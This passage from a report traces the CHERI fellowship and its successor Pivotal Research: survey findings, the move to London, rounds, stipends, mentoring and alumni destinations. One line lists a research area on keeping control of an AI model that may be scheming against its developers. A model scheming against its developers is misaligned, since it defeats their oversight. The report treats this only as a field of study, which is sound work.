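A favour meant something like an introduction, advice on a job application or comments on a draft. In a cohort the size of CHERI's, ten people is half of the other fellows. Remote fellows also felt much less part of a community.

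CHERI wanted to find out whether meeting for part of the summer would bring most of the benefit of meeting for all of it, and on these measures it did. Fellows who met for part of the time felt about as much part of the group as those who lived and worked together, and had about as many contacts. Most CHERI fellows spent little more than a week and a weekend together. Fully in-person fellows enjoyed themselves more, by about one point out of ten, but everyone's scores were high, at around 8 or 9.

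This was encouraging for anyone who wanted to run a cheap programme, yet CHERI brought its fellows to Geneva for the whole summer in 2023. It did not publish its reasons. People may do better research in a shared office, which the survey had not measured, and that could have been reason enough.

Remote work need not leave people feeling isolated. *Comparing undergraduate research experiences before, during, and after the COVID-19 quarantine* covers a four-week summer programme that ran in person in 2019, remotely in 2020 and as a mixture in 2021, with 26 to 34 students a year. The students' sense of belonging and confidence in research rose from the first day to the last, despite the changes of format. Unlike these students, SERI's remote fellows belonged to a programme in which others were meeting in person. That may be harder, though the two studies also asked about different things.

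### Three programmes that differ in everything

SERI, CHERI and CERI differed in too many ways to serve as a natural experiment, which needs groups that happen to differ in only one respect. L Rudolf L saw the three programmes as a chance for one, but if CERI's fellows were happier than CHERI's, the cause could be the Cambridge college, the longer summer, the much tougher selection or the mentors.

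The comparison of partly and fully in-person fellows has the same problem, because almost all of CHERI's respondents were partly in person and almost all of CERI's were fully in person. The remote fellows came almost entirely from SERI. SERI had people in all three groups, so comparing its fellows with each other keeps the programme and the pay the same, but those who could travel to California may have differed from those who could not.

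A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. Thomas-Walters recommends this for AI safety programmes. They usually score their applicants and know how to contact them, and their rankings near the cut-off are not much better than chance. If fellows just above the cut-off later do much better than applicants just below it, the programme probably helped. She audited 17 programmes, including ERA, and none had published such a comparison.

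CHERI would have struggled to compare its fellows with rejected applicants on its own. It had few applicants, and because it favoured some newcomers, it may not have had a single ranking with a clear cutoff. SERI, CHERI and CERI together had about 1,055 applications for 78 places, though some people probably applied to more than one programme. The organisers could have sent the JERIS career question to the people they turned down, and checked a few years later who was working in the field.

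## What became of the programme and the people who ran it?

On 3 April 2024 CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research and announced that its next fellowship would be in London. It changed its name because it no longer worked only in Switzerland. Only the fellowship moved, not the organisation as a whole.

A reader named Oscar questioned the move in the comments on *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship*. He accepted that fellows in London would meet more people in the field and might find mentors more easily. But he thought the fellowship would stand out less from ERA's, in Cambridge, and from MATS, a large programme that trains AI safety researchers. Mainland Europe had fewer such programmes.

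The organisers largely agreed with him on both sides of the question. They moved mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. They had also found that a fellowship alone is a poor way to build a new centre for the field, because it lasts only a season and does little to keep people in the city afterwards. Gooen had also noticed people leaving Geneva in 2021. The organisers were drawn to London by the other people in the office. Access to mentors mattered less to them, because they expected most fellows to talk to their mentors online wherever they were.

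That office was the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace. Its other tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

Oscar's objection applies more to Geneva than to the fellows. By 2023 CHERI accepted applicants from any country, so a student's other options hardly depended on where CHERI was based. Geneva lost a yearly gathering of young researchers, but in the organisers' experience such gatherings had not built a lasting community.

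Pivotal has plenty of competition in London, though. In November 2026, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) included MATS, which has places in London; ARENA, a short London bootcamp for engineers; and LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in the same office as Pivotal. LASR Labs pays £15,000, or about £1,150 a week. Pivotal's 2026 stipends were £670 to £890 a week, and its £2,000 towards housing did not quite make up the difference.

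### Who runs it now

Naomi Nederlof stepped down as director in 2024 and became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, who had been CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker became co-directors. Räuker came from ERA, where he had managed research on technical AI safety.

Both men were still co-directors in late 2025, when BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* advertised them as speakers at an event for applicants. BlueDot Impact gave Räuker the same title for another event in 2026. It is unclear what Nederlof did later. Her staff page at the Centre for Effective Altruism still describes her as CHERI's executive director, so it probably dates from before the change.

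Early in 2024, while still using its old name, CHERI advertised for several research managers in biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety. Research managers work alongside each fellow's mentor, helping the fellow with project scope, progress and career plans. The advertisement is among Tilman Räuker's posts, and he has also written about good practice in managing early-career researchers.

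The new posts made the programme more like its Cambridge counterpart, which already had subject specialists in 2022. Adding specialists was a sensible response to the slightly lower ratings that CHERI's fellows gave their mentors that year, though the organisers did not connect the two.

### From proposals to named mentors

Pivotal counts CHERI's three summers as its first three rounds. The next five rounds each lasted nine weeks, and from 2025 Pivotal ran two a year.

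| Round | Dates | Stipend | How fellows found a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1 July to 30 August 2024 | £5,000 | After acceptance, with a research manager |
| Fifth | 3 February to 4 April 2025 | £5,000 | After acceptance, with a research manager |
| Sixth | Third quarter of 2025 | £5,000 | Applied to named mentors |
| Seventh | 9 February to 10 April 2026 | £6,000 to £8,000 | Applied to named mentors |
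| Eighth | 29 June to 28 August 2026 | £6,000 or £8,000 | Applied to named mentors |

In 2024 applicants submitted a preliminary research proposal. Accepted applicants then worked with a research manager to revise it and look for a suitable mentor. Pivotal especially welcomed people with little experience and a deep interest in the subject, which was similar to Nederlof's earlier policy of taking some newcomers.

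*My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, by a fellow with legal training, describes how this worked. The fellow received an offer in December and, before the programme began in February, worked out with a research manager which direction to explore and who might be a good mentor. The fellow already knew that the broad subject would be when AI companies should be liable for harm, particularly under UK law. This was probably the 2025 round, since a year later most applicants would have chosen a mentor before they had an offer.

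For the sixth round, Pivotal Research reversed the order by first publishing a list of mentors and the questions they wanted to work on. Applicants then applied to one or more mentors. The organisers expected projects to have a sensible scope from the start, because the mentors had already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor, but it advised those who did to apply to ERA as well.

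The new order suits students who want to join an existing line of research. It also removes a risk CHERI faced in 2021, when it had money for ten students before it had enough people to advise them. It suits students less well if they arrive with an unusual idea of their own, as several of CHERI's fellows did.

By 2026 the application had several stages. The main form took most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they chose. Shortlisted applicants recorded a short video interview, did a task for the mentor and had a personal interview.

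### Extensions, and a longer fellowship

In March 2025 Pivotal was still exploring whether it could support strong projects after the nine weeks. By November it was offering funded extensions of up to six months. Someone with a full extension could stay for about eight months, compared with eight weeks in Geneva. The extensions and the second round each year partly solved the problem of a seasonal programme that people leave as soon as it ends.

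Pivotal Research said in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, its announcement of the seventh round, that about 70% of recent fellows stayed on. In April 2026 it reported accepting about 90% of extension requests in its latest cohort. It did not say how many fellows had asked, so the 90% figure does not show whether a larger share were staying.

Pivotal's round starting on 18 January 2027 lasts 15 weeks. Extensions are no longer standard, though a few exceptional projects may still get one. The organisers want fellows to publish quickly and move into jobs as soon as possible. They also plan to arrange seed funding for projects that ought to become organisations.

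The new 15-week format is six weeks longer than the old nine-week fellowship, but about 20 weeks shorter than the old fellowship with a full six-month extension. As recently as April 2026, Pivotal had called extensions a substantial part of what it offered. The new format makes sense if most fellows are ready for a job after 15 weeks, but Pivotal has no results from it yet.

### Mostly AI

CHERI's fellows could study almost any threat to humanity's future. The 2024 call was narrower, offering places in technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Two of those three subjects were about AI, compared with only one of the seven posts known to come from CHERI's summers. Pivotal Research (2024) then advertised the fifth round as a chance to build a network among AI safety researchers.

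From the sixth round, the programme covered biology only where it overlaps with AI, for example in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The call for the seventh round listed 20 projects or research areas with their mentors. Only one involved biology, and it too was about evaluating AI. Others covered the effect of US export controls, Chinese AI governance, and how to keep control of a model that may be scheming against its developers.

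Space settlement would not fit this list, so neither of the known authors from 2022 could easily repeat their project at Pivotal today. Citrini, who wrote about the ethics of AI in 2021, would have a better chance. The 20 areas included decision theory and the place of digital minds in society.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg combined Pivotal's list with the projects of three other programmes to see which subjects the field was training newcomers to work on.

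Pivotal Research (2026) scheduled a separate programme for biology, the first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, to run from 3 August to 2 October 2026 in the same London office. The organisers use "biosecurity" for the whole field, in which people often stress prevention, such as laboratory safety and controls on access to dangerous pathogens. They use "biodefense" for protection once prevention has failed, which includes detecting an outbreak, shielding people from it and responding to it.

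The terms were much like those of the AI fellowship, with nine weeks of mentored work and a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, but extensions could last only two months. Pivotal planned for more than 20 fellows and encouraged group projects, which L Rudolf L had recommended after the 2022 survey. Possible subjects included protective equipment, medical treatments and mirror life (organisms that scientists might one day build from mirror images of life's molecules). One mentor worked at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that, under its old name, had funded CHERI.

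Applicants did not need a background in biology. Pivotal also wanted engineers, policy specialists and economists, and people who would run projects rather than do research. Rémi T had made the case for economists in one of CHERI's first summer projects.

The organisers gave three reasons for starting the programme. They considered biological risk one of the most pressing threats to humanity and expected advances in AI to increase it. They thought their way of running AI fellowships would work for biology too. They also believed so few people worked on biodefense that even one cohort could matter a lot. This last claim depends on fellows staying in the field, and a nine-week programme can do only a little to ensure that.

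### Where the fellows went

On 20 April 2026 Pivotal Research published its fullest set of figures, all self-reported. It had 129 alumni from seven cohorts and typically accepted about 3% of applicants. Fellows rated the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it.

Its "net promoter score" was 64. This is the percentage of respondents who give a 9 or 10 when asked whether they would recommend something, minus the percentage who give 6 or less. So at least 64% of respondents gave a 9 or 10. Pivotal warned that satisfaction scores are easy to game and do not measure the impact of research.

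The 3% acceptance rate is far lower than CHERI's in 2022, when about one applicant in four got a place. At 3%, a cohort of 25 requires more than 800 applicants. If each of them spends an hour on the main form and applies to three mentors, they collectively spend about 60 to 80 hours per place, before any interviews. Pivotal still offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a person it went on to accept, up from $100 in 2024, evidently because it believed that some of the best candidates would not apply unprompted.

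The seven cohorts include CHERI's three summers. If the 2021 programme filled all its 14 places and the 2023 group was as large as that of 2022, then 56 of the 129 alumni, or about 43%, were CHERI fellows. Pivotal's list of destinations does not separate them from the London fellows:

- The employers and research programmes were the UK government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, GovAI, SaferAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the AI Futures Project, Timaeus, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Anthropic's fellowship.
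- Alumni had founded PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai.
- Others had started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, the Swiss university EPFL and the Max Planck institutes.

Pivotal named no individuals, so the list doesn't show what became of anyone from the summers of 2021 to 2023. In an earlier version, from March 2025, Pivotal credited fellows "from recent years" with founding Catalyze Impact, Prism Eval and another organisation, KIRA. CHERI had run three of the four rounds finished by then, so some of the founders may well have been CHERI fellows.

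The 2024 advertisement for research managers is more useful because it appeared before the first London fellowship, so the alumni it described must have come from CHERI's summer programmes. According to the advertisement, some had published research on AI governance with leading organisations, some had shaped government policy on catastrophic risks from inside government, and some had become technical AI safety researchers. But it was a recruitment notice, and it gave no numbers for any of these groups.

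Besides the work on liability, the EA Forum's page for Pivotal lists two posts whose dates fit the 2024 fellowship. One, by a user called michel, appeared two weeks before the fellowship ended and is about how countries might share the economic gains from AI. The other, by Luise, appeared three days after it ended and is about whether the US government will control the first AGI, and how often governments have taken control in comparable cases. It isn't certain that either piece of work began at Pivotal, but both are about AI governance, one of the fields in that year's call.

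### The Stanford and Cambridge programmes

CERI's successor, ERA, had received about $1.75 million from Open Philanthropy by December 2023, according to the EA Forum. That is nearly four times the grants CHERI is known to have received for its three summers. ERA now focuses on AI. Its next ten-week fellowship in Cambridge begins on 18 January 2027, the same day as Pivotal's. In 2025, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship* still offered ten-week projects on existential risks in general, but only to Stanford students, as in its first year.
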